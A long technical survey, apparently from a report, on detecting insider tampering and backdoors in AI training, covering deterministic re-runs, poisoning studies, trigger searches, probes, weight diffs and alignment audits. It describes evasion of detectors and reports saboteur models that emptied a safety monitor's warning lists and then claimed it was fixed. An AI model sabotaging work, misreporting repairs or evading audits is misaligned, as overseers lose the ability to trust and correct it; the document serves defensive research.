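Any method with a tolerance will pass a change smaller than the tolerance. The solution is to remove the rounding differences that make a tolerance necessary. These differences arise because the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Software that fixes the order of the additions makes a re-run match the original to the last bit.

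How much repeatability slows training depends on the range of hardware that must produce the same result. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation always gives the same result on the same machine and software, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different kinds of hardware. They needed reproducibility because they wanted outsiders to be able to check any step of Open-1B on an ordinary computer. Training took about five times as long as with standard software on the same six machines. The expense limited the team to a tenth of the data used to train a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B averaged 25.4 on benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo.

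A laboratory that checks its own runs can use the same type of processor and software for the repeat, so deterministic training should be enough to reproduce the original results exactly. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, although it slows some calculations. The gradient calculation for the model's attention mechanism can lose up to 37.9% of its speed, and *DASH* recovers part of that loss with a better schedule. *OVIG* (2026), however, argues that exact repetition is hard to combine with the optimisations that developers rely on. It proposes checking that gradients match within a tolerance based on measurements of harmless variation.

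*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested exact repetition on the fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model) of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 repeated steps matched to the last bit, and making training deterministic added only 9% to 13% to the time per step. On the models checked for accuracy, deterministic and ordinary training differed by at most 0.011 percentage points. These were short runs, so they don't show that exact repetition would add as little time for a frontier model trained on thousands of processors.

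Exact repetition might also fill the gap that Choi and colleagues left for reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have helped make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. The model's own answers must also be repeatable, which cut the speed of generating them by about 61.5% in an early version and about 34% in SGLang.

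### Finding the step where two runs part

If a repeated run ends with a different result from the original, someone has to find where the two diverged. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes an efficient way to search for that point. It considers a customer who hires two companies to train the same model and receives two different results. The customer cannot afford to repeat the training but can act as a referee between the companies.

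Each company first sends the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints spread over the run. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the two companies' hashes differ, so the disagreement began in the interval just before it. Both companies rerun that interval, save 20 checkpoints within it and send their hashes. The search continues until it reaches a single training step, and then a single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee reruns only that operation to see which company is wrong. With 20 checkpoints per round, four rounds would be enough to find one step in a run as long as Open-1B's, and each company would rerun less than 6% of its work.

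Verde requires at least one honest company and two full runs, and a laboratory won't pay for two full runs of a frontier model. But the search would work just as well inside one laboratory after a trusted team had repeated one part of the run and got a different result. Once they had the exact step, investigators would know what time to look up in the access records and which batch of data to read.

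The search requires hashes to compare. Open-1B's developers hashed the model after every step, which took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Hashing only the saved checkpoints would take very little time, and the laboratory could produce the other hashes when it needed them.

### How many stretches to repeat

Suppose a laboratory divides a run into 1,000 segments and repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. This uses a tenth of the original computing time. If an insider altered one segment, the chance of catching it is 10%. If the insider altered ten, the chance of catching at least one is about 65%. When the laboratory repeats a share f of the segments and m of them are altered, the chance is roughly

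1 − (1 − f)^m

| Segments altered, out of 1,000 | Repeat 1% | Repeat 10% | Repeat 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% | over 99% |

Random sampling is therefore good at catching tampering that continues through much of a run but poor at catching tampering confined to one segment, because a laboratory would have to repeat 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching it.

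The laboratory can do better by deliberately choosing some of the segments it repeats. One honest training step usually moves the parameters only slightly, so a single altered step is unlikely to do much harm unless somebody replaces the whole checkpoint. A replacement would tend to show up as an unusually large jump between two checkpoints, and the laboratory could repeat every segment with such a jump. It should also repeat any segment in which somebody changed the settings, and the last segment, since the end of the run is a natural place to swap the model. The rest can be a random sample, drawn after the run has finished so that nobody knows in advance which segments are safe to alter.

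Restarts allow some checks without extra training. Each time Donaghy and colleagues restarted Open-1B, they went back to the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps that the earlier session had already completed. They compared the hashes of the two versions to confirm that the restart had worked. A laboratory with deterministic training could do the same after every crash.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines re-runs of randomly chosen steps with a fingerprint of every step that takes little compute to make. The software multiplies the model's parameters by a fixed set of numbers, which reduces them to a much smaller set, and hashes the result. The fingerprint at the end of one step has to match the fingerprint at the start of the next, so anyone who edits the parameters in between runs a high risk of causing a mismatch. The re-runs check the steps themselves. The software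 signs each entry and adds it to an append-only log.

The method assumes that the trainer controls the training code, data and storage, as many insiders do. It also assumes that the trainer cannot alter the small program that signs the entries, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect this program by making its code very hard to read or change, which they describe as an engineering assumption. A laboratory would be safer if the insider had no access to the signing program.

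The measured costs of these systems vary widely, partly because the teams compared them with different baselines:

| System | What the team trained | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| *ReplayAudit* | Fine-tuning of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 9–13% more time per step |
| Liu and Sharma | A model with 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Arun and colleagues | A model with 1 billion parameters on one processor | 67% more time |
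| Donaghy and colleagues | A model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 processors | About five times the total time |

Repeating steps exactly should rarely produce a mismatch when nobody has tampered with the run, but nobody has measured how often this happens over a long run. *ReplayAudit* found no mismatches in 2,100 steps, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700. At that rate, an audit that repeated 100 segments of 100 steps each would produce about 14 false mismatches. Silent hardware errors and small differences in software are the obvious causes. A laboratory should repeat a mismatched step on another machine before it suspects anyone.

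### What an exact repeat cannot reveal

A perfect match shows that the recorded code, applied to the recorded data, produced the recorded model, but not that the code or data were sound. If an insider poisoned the dataset before the laboratory recorded its hash, the repeat will use the same poisoned documents and produce the same poisoned model. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' sabotaged experiments, the researcher set the learning rate far too low, and a repeat with that setting would have matched exactly.

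An exact repeat of a training step will not reveal a bug that affects both runs. When a bug in Open-1B gave part of the model a gradient of zero, repeating the step would have produced the same zero. A rising gradient in the log revealed the bug, so a laboratory needs to examine its logs as well as repeat steps. Likewise, if an insider has altered a library used by both the original run and the repeat, their results will match. Repeating the run with independently written software could expose the change, but the results would probably no longer match bit for bit.

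Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases. They say it establishes with certainty which data the model learned from, and so exposes a backdoor planted with undisclosed data. This holds only for the training steps that someone has re-run. The audit also doesn't reveal a backdoor planted in the disclosed data, and someone would still have to find the harmful documents among the roughly 330 million that those data include.

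A verified record makes a later investigation easier. Liu and Sharma's system can be used to check whether a particular example was in the training data. If a laboratory discovers a suspicious document a year after training, it can check whether the model was trained on that document and, if so, which checkpoints were saved before that. It could then go back to one of those checkpoints instead of discarding the model.

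### Inferring the training order from the finished model

Sometimes the intermediate checkpoints no longer exist, leaving only a finished model and a list of the data that supposedly went into it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that the model retains a faint trace of the order of its training data. A language model memorizes recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, but the earlier ones also leave traces, like the erased text beneath the newer writing in a palimpsest.

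To run the test, an investigator takes a large random sample of the training examples, measures the probability the model assigns to each one, and calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. If the model came from the recorded run, it should tend to assign higher probabilities to later examples. If the model is independent of that run, the correlation should differ from zero only by chance.

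The real correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With n examples, chance alone produces a correlation of about 1 ÷ √n. A real correlation of 0.01 would be undetectable in 1,000 examples, where chance produces about 0.03, but in a million examples it would be about ten times what chance produces. Subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated model gives to the same text removes much of the noise and cuts the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten.

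Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six of them, the chance of a correlation that strong in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an investigator can also set the false-positive rate to any level, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the data contain.

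The test also found an error in a public record. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, states that it was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. But what the model had memorized matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates, and the probability of such a match arising by chance was about one in 10⁶⁰. The test doesn't show how the error happened, and someone may have mixed up two files. It does show that a finished model can be inconsistent with its documentation even when the people who use it have noticed nothing wrong.

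A laboratory could use the test to check whether somebody had replaced a model with one from a different run. It would be much less useful against an insider who took the genuine model and trained it a little further on harmful data. The test is meant to recognise a model after fine-tuning, so it would still link the altered model to the genuine run. It also does not cover examples missing from the recorded list, which would include any that an insider had added.

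## Testing a finished model for poisoning and backdoors

Repeating a training run exactly reproduces any poison already in the data, so a laboratory also has to look for hidden behaviour in the finished model. The people looking usually don't know whether the model has a backdoor or what would trigger it. Researchers can still test a detection method by planting backdoors of their own and counting how many it finds.

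### How few documents can poison a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

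The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens.

The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because it is easy to measure during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They also tested a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and one planted during fine-tuning that made it comply with harmful requests. In all three cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that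 turns a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this, with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then turned them into agents with three rounds of clean training. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that the attacker had chosen. One kind of trigger could occur in a user's ordinary request, and the other was a rare string that somebody would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt:

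| Model size (parameters) | Trigger in an ordinary request | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were thus more vulnerable, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, and without the trigger the poisoned models almost never issued the command. The backdoor barely worked right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned to hold a conversation. It emerged during the first round of clean training, so a laboratory that tested only the pretrained model could have missed it.

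This backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish one. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, still ten times the number in the earlier study, the largest model responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither is precise. We can't tell how much of the difference between the studies comes from the different backdoor behaviour and how much from the extra training.

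Further training on clean data does not reliably disable a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training on clean examples of preferred answers disabled a backdoor planted in an earlier round of fine-tuning. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor almost unchanged (92.0% before, 91.3% after).

An insider who can edit the training data can add poisoned documents directly, without having to plant them on the web and hope that the laboratory collects them. Finding these documents afterwards would be hard. If 250 were hidden among 330 million, about the size of Open-1B's dataset, a random 1% sample would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. But somebody would have to read 3.3 million documents and recognise the poisoned one, which would stand out if it were gibberish but not if it were ordinary prose with one false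 statement.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a strict mathematical sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

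Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. For any test that runs in a reasonable time,

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) ≈ 0

These two probabilities are the test's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. A test that caught 80% of such backdoors would also flag about 80% of honestly trained models.

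One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a component to the classifier that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The bank therefore won't find the backdoor by testing the classifier, however many applications it tries. Somebody who examined the classifier's internals might still notice the extra component, since this construction doesn't hide it.

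Their other construction stays hidden even if the bank can see every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that starts with a layer of random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The company trains the network correctly on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about geometric lattices that is thought to be so hard that cryptographers base new codes on it. However, anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can work out the key.

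The result doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The fully hidden construction covers small networks with one hidden layer, whereas training a language model adjusts all its layers over many thousands of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. Their proofs also concern a trainer who builds the classifier directly or tampers with its random numbers, not someone who secretly adds documents to a dataset.

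In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that poisoning alone can't produce this kind of secrecy. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule by labelling examples according to whether they should set off the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a sequence, the attackers' models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all the numbers using secret weights, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

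The argument holds only if the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor, and getting those is usually the hard part. It also doesn't cover an insider who can edit a model's parameters or choose its random numbers. A laboratory can stop insiders from choosing the random numbers by deriving the seed from a hash of the data, as Choi and colleagues proposed for training records, and using re-execution to confirm that the run used that seed.

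An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues propose making several copies of each input, adding random noise to each copy, and averaging the classifier's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, the alteration no longer matters. The method fails if the attacker can make larger changes without anyone noticing, and too much noise reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. It also works better for numerical inputs than for text, where a small random change can alter the meaning.

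They also show that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training has no effect on it, which would keep that training from removing a backdoor. A laboratory would probably notice, because it routinely fine-tunes its models and would see that this one did not change.

### Searching for the trigger

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams built detectors, and government testers ran them on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are others to compare them with, but the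 signs of a backdoor are harder to pick out in large models.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a behaviour to the input that causes it, and it was arguably the more successful approach in TrojAI's competitions. In a language model, a typical search goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour to look for, such as agreeing to a harmful request.
2. Add an arbitrary string of tokens to a set of prompts.
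3. Calculate which replacement tokens would make the behaviour more likely, try them and keep the best.
4. Repeat until the string stops improving, then test it on new prompts.

A string that works as a trigger may not have been planted. TrojAI's researchers found that models that nobody has tampered with often develop "natural trojans" by learning false associations, such as between cows and grass. These are worth repairing because an insider or outsider could exploit them in the same way as a planted backdoor, but they would be poor grounds for accusing anyone.

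Language models make the search much harder because they accept so many possible inputs, and because the trigger may be an idea rather than a particular phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods obsolete, and that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger searches on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender knew which bad behaviour to look for and had the model's parameters, but had no training data or clean version of the model. Three search methods of the kind above never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that make many models misbehave whether or not they are backdoored. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports the same problem, and adds that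 some techniques can flag a poisoned model, though none reliably reveals its backdoor.

A much cruder method did better in Hughes and colleagues' tests. They tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender would need luck to include the trigger. Testing 24,000 tokens this way takes 3.6 million prompts, and testing every ordered pair of them would take about 86 billion.

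Microsoft's scanner shortens the list by getting the model to reveal candidates itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that models memorise poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner works in three stages:

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which often leads the model to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data.
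2. It picks out suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. It scores each string by its effects. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make the output much less random. Incomplete versions of it often work too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with one fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. If 1% of a laboratory's models were poisoned, about 47% of flagged models would be poisoned at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 4% at a rate of 20%.

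The scanner is less reliable when the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several. An insider who knew how the scanner worked could train the model not to respond to incomplete triggers, which would remove one of the signs the scanner relies on.

### Reading internal activations

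A model's activations are the numbers it calculates inside its layers while processing a prompt. They can show that something unusual is happening even when nobody knows the trigger. One simple tool is a linear probe, which an investigator can build as follows:

1. Run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and record its activations.
2. Find the direction in which the activations differ between the two sides of each pair.
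3. Measure how far the activations for any new prompt lie in that direction, and use this as a suspicion score.

Probes have worked very well on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the contrasting prompts had nothing to do with the trigger. But a probe can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for deciding beforehand whether the model is safe.

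Another method tries to infer a backdoor's trigger from the model's activations before anyone uses the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The method ranked related phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. These results would give an investigator a good idea of where to look next, but they wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous.

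An internal signal can also accompany a backdoor's behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with harmless backdoors that switched them from English to another language. Some internal features reliably detected the trigger, but changing those features did not usefully control the behaviour. A laboratory that disabled such features might therefore leave the backdoor working.

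### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Fine-tuning changes a model much less than pretraining does, so the difference between the versions before and after may reveal what somebody taught it. Outsiders often lack the earlier version, but a laboratory should have it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this. Their best method has three steps:

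1. Subtract the earlier model's parameters from the later one's, layer by layer.
2. Find the few directions in which the change was strongest.
3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how the remaining layers would turn it into output.

For a backdoor that makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The researchers tried the method on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways and made a second, harder-to-detect version of each model, which gave 12 cases. In 11 of them, the method's first ten words included one that named the backdoor's behaviour.

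Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, so that result isn't a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice the word among lists from many layers and directions. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method, which looks for the trigger, ranked it just as highly in these harmless controls. A high ranking therefore shows that the model learned to recognize the trigger, but it isn't evidence that the model does anything bad in response. Without the controls, a comparison with the earlier model would have made this look like a successful detection.

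Methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text did badly when the backdoored model had also been trained to behave like its predecessor on such text. Comparing parameters still worked in that case but failed when the researchers rearranged or restricted the changes to the parameters. The other methods could still detect those changes. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a laboratory should use at least one method that compares parameters and at least one that compares activations or outputs.

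*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method with a similar strength and weakness. The method reads a fine-tuned model's parameters without running the model, and it can rank part of the trigger first among all tokens in the vocabulary. But when the attacker knew which part of the model the method examined, it recovered the trigger in none of 16 models.

False alarms look more manageable when these comparisons are used to monitor prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite *Watch the Weights*, a method that flags prompts whose activations match the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model. It stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. For a model that handles millions of requests a day, a 1% rate would still mean tens of thousands of false alarms daily.

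These methods all require a clean earlier version of the model. If an insider poisoned the pretraining data, the only clean checkpoint may be from so early in training that it had learned hardly anything, and the difference between it and the finished model would include nearly everything the model learned.

### Looking for hidden goals

In a behavioural audit, auditors question the model, give it tasks that might elicit bad behaviour, and examine what it does, sometimes with help from the methods above. They don't need to assume that there is a trigger phrase, so an audit could also reveal a model that pursues a hidden goal in many situations.

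In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged investigators to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave the same task to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search data and examine the model's internals. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to settle on an early theory. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures measure only sensitivity. Measuring the false positive rate would require testing the agent on models without a hidden goal.

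How a behaviour was planted affects how easily an audit finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties, and trained not to confess when asked. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made audits harder. A success rate measured on one set of planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to how well an audit would detect poisoning done in another way.

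### Anthropic's test with open saboteurs

Anthropic audits its models before release partly to check that they would not sabotage the company's research. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested these audits on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, mixed with two benign ones. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work. The saboteurs' training examples were based on real internal use and showed the model deleting files, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers.

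None of the three models was trained to hide its sabotage from auditors. The instructions used to produce the training examples for two of them asked for subtle sabotage, but both models still sometimes sabotaged work openly. The third learned from instructions that asked for as much damage as possible.

An automated agent first ran the usual tests on each model, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs without being told. He got all five right:

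| Model | Auditor's estimate that it was a saboteur | Automated sabotage score clearly raised? |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with internal knowledge | Below 50% | No |
| Benign, also trained on documents about Claude's constitution | Below 50% | No |
| Saboteur, subtle examples from coding and questions | Above 97% | No |
| Saboteur, subtle coding examples and documents describing its sabotage | Above 97% | No |
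| Saboteur, destructive coding examples | Above 97% | Yes |

Some cases in the transcripts were blatant. One model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for, then reported that the monitor was fixed. Another model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Even so, the automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteur models. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost that evidence when summarising thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

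The benign models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude models. One gave a clearly misleading report when acting as a monitor, and the auditor said he would have investigated such warning signs further in a real audit. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

Five models are too few to estimate error rates reliably. Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 37%, and raising no false alarms on two models is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as about 78%. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

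The bigger limitation is that a real saboteur would probably try to hide. It could make mistakes that look honest, behave well whenever it suspected a test, or keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues say that catching deliberately poor work might require comparing a model's average performance across many tasks, and that their automated agents don't yet do this well. Their test supports the claim that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotages it openly, but provides almost no evidence about whether it would notice one that has learned to conceal the sabotage.

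### What a file fingerprint can and cannot reveal

Comparing a model file's hash, or fingerprint, with the one recorded at approval shows whether somebody has swapped the file, however well the insider has hidden the change. This check is far more reliable than these tests, which aren't needed for that purpose.

But a matching hash only shows that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, the laboratory will record the hash of a poisoned model, and every later copy will match it. Signing the checkpoint would prove who approved it, but would not make it safe. The laboratory still has to test the model before recording the hash, and the tests can miss a backdoor.

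A mismatch may only mean that somebody saved the model in a different format. If the laboratory still has the approved file, it can compare the two models' parameters directly, and it can use the approved model as the clean predecessor that Petrowitsch and colleagues' methods need. It should scan the unfamiliar file for malware before opening it because, as Microsoft points out, an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file that runs when the model is loaded.

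## The records an AI laboratory would need

Training software already produces many of the records a laboratory would need to expose tampering, but the people and agents whose work appears in these records can usually change or delete them.

### Which record exposes which kind of tampering

The last column of this table gives related problems that would leave the record looking normal:

| Tampering | Record that would expose it | Sign of tampering | What it would miss |
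|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful edit to training code or a shared library | Exact version of all the code that ran, with the author and reviewer of each change | The code that ran differs from the approved version | A harmful edit that the reviewer approved |
| Training data added, removed or relabelled | Hash of the dataset, and the order in which the run used it | The data or their order no longer match | Poison already present when the laboratory took the hash |
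| Starting values chosen instead of drawn at random | The seeds and the rule that produced them | The seeds do not follow the rule | A tampered random number generator that a repeat would also use |
| Settings altered during a run | Every configuration change, with its time and account | A change that nobody approved | A bad setting chosen at the start |
| Checkpoint replaced or edited | Checkpoint lineage | Repeating the recorded steps gives a different hash | Damage done through the recorded code or data |
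| Score changed or answers swapped | Every raw answer, with the seed and the model's hash | A second marking or a repeat gives a different result | Test questions leaked into training |
| Marking made too generous | Hash of the grader and its instructions | The grader that ran differs from the approved one | A grader that was too generous when approved |
| Unfavourable results left out | Every run that started, including abandoned ones | Processor time that no reported run accounts for | Experiments that nobody ran |
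| Action under a colleague's account | Access by people and AI agents, with each agent's instructions and reasoning | The account was active when its owner was away | Use of a colleague's unlocked computer |

To record checkpoint lineage, the laboratory stores each checkpoint's hash, the checkpoint it came from, and the code, data and settings used for the steps in between. A checkpoint with no earlier checkpoint on record needs an explanation.

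Records of abandoned runs are probably the ones laboratories are most likely to throw away, since a failed run looks worthless. But a reviewer needs them to judge whether a reported result is the best of many attempts. Researchers may forget to list these runs or prefer not to, but the scheduler, the program that assigns processors to jobs, can log every run as it starts. If a project used 10,000 processor-hours and the runs in its report account for 6,500, somebody should be able to explain how the other 3,500 were used. The explanation will usually be innocent, such as debugging.

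No row in the table covers a badly designed experiment, which was the hardest kind of sabotage for Shenoy and colleagues' auditors to find. A plan dated before the first run helps a little, because an auditor can check whether the researcher changed the measure of success after seeing the results. It doesn't help if the plan was bad from the start.

Most of these records are tiny compared with the model and cost little to store, but checkpoints are much larger. If a model has a trillion parameters and the software needs 14 bytes per parameter to resume training, each checkpoint takes 14 terabytes and a hundred take 1,400 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs $28,000 a month, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model. A laboratory with thousands of checkpoints could keep every checkpoint's hash but only one full checkpoint in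 ten. If its training is deterministic, it can recreate a discarded checkpoint by repeating the steps from the last one kept before it, then compare the new checkpoint's hash with the stored one.

### How an append-only log works

An append-only log links its entries so that changing an old one disturbs everything after it. Each new fingerprint is a hash of the previous fingerprint together with the new entry:

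new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)

A real hash is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a much simpler rule. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The entries are the numbers of right answers that three successive checkpoints gave on a 198-question test, and the starting fingerprint is 0. The last column shows what happens if somebody later raises the second entry from 138 to 148:

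| Entry | Right answers | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | 10 × 0 + 131 = 131 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 138 | 10 × 34 + 138 = 478 | 90 | 3 |
| 3 | 142 | 10 × 90 + 142 = 1,042 | 72 | 75 |

Nobody edited the third entry, but its fingerprint changed from 72 to 75, so a colleague who remembers only the number 72 can tell that something earlier in the log is different. The same would be true of a log with a million entries.

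A forger could easily cheat the simple rule by changing the entry in the second row to 41, which would also give 90 and so leave every fingerprint intact. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same one.

Checking a long chain of hashes requires recalculating every hash in it. Public logs of website security certificates avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree, where each hash combines two from the level below. To confirm that one entry is among a million, a checker needs only about 20 hashes, because a million halved 20 times is roughly one.

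### Who should hold the latest fingerprint

An insider who controls the log can defeat the chain by recalculating the fingerprints. After changing 138 to 148, the insider replaces the fingerprints 90 and 72 with 3 and 75. Every fingerprint is now correct, and someone who has only the log will find nothing wrong with it. The change can be detected only if somebody else recorded 72 beforehand. That record would also expose the deletion of the third entry, because 72 would no longer appear in the log.

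The laboratory therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to someone the insider does not control, and send it often, because the insider can still rewrite anything added since the last copy was sent. Sending one every minute for a year would take about 17 megabytes. A second department might be independent enough if the suspect is one researcher, but not if the suspect is an administrator who runs both departments' servers. Two outside holders are better than one, since an insider could otherwise show different versions of the log to different people. In the dispute Simonsohn describes over the allegedly backdated file, Harvard's early copy of Francesca Gino's laptop was useful because it was already outside her control.

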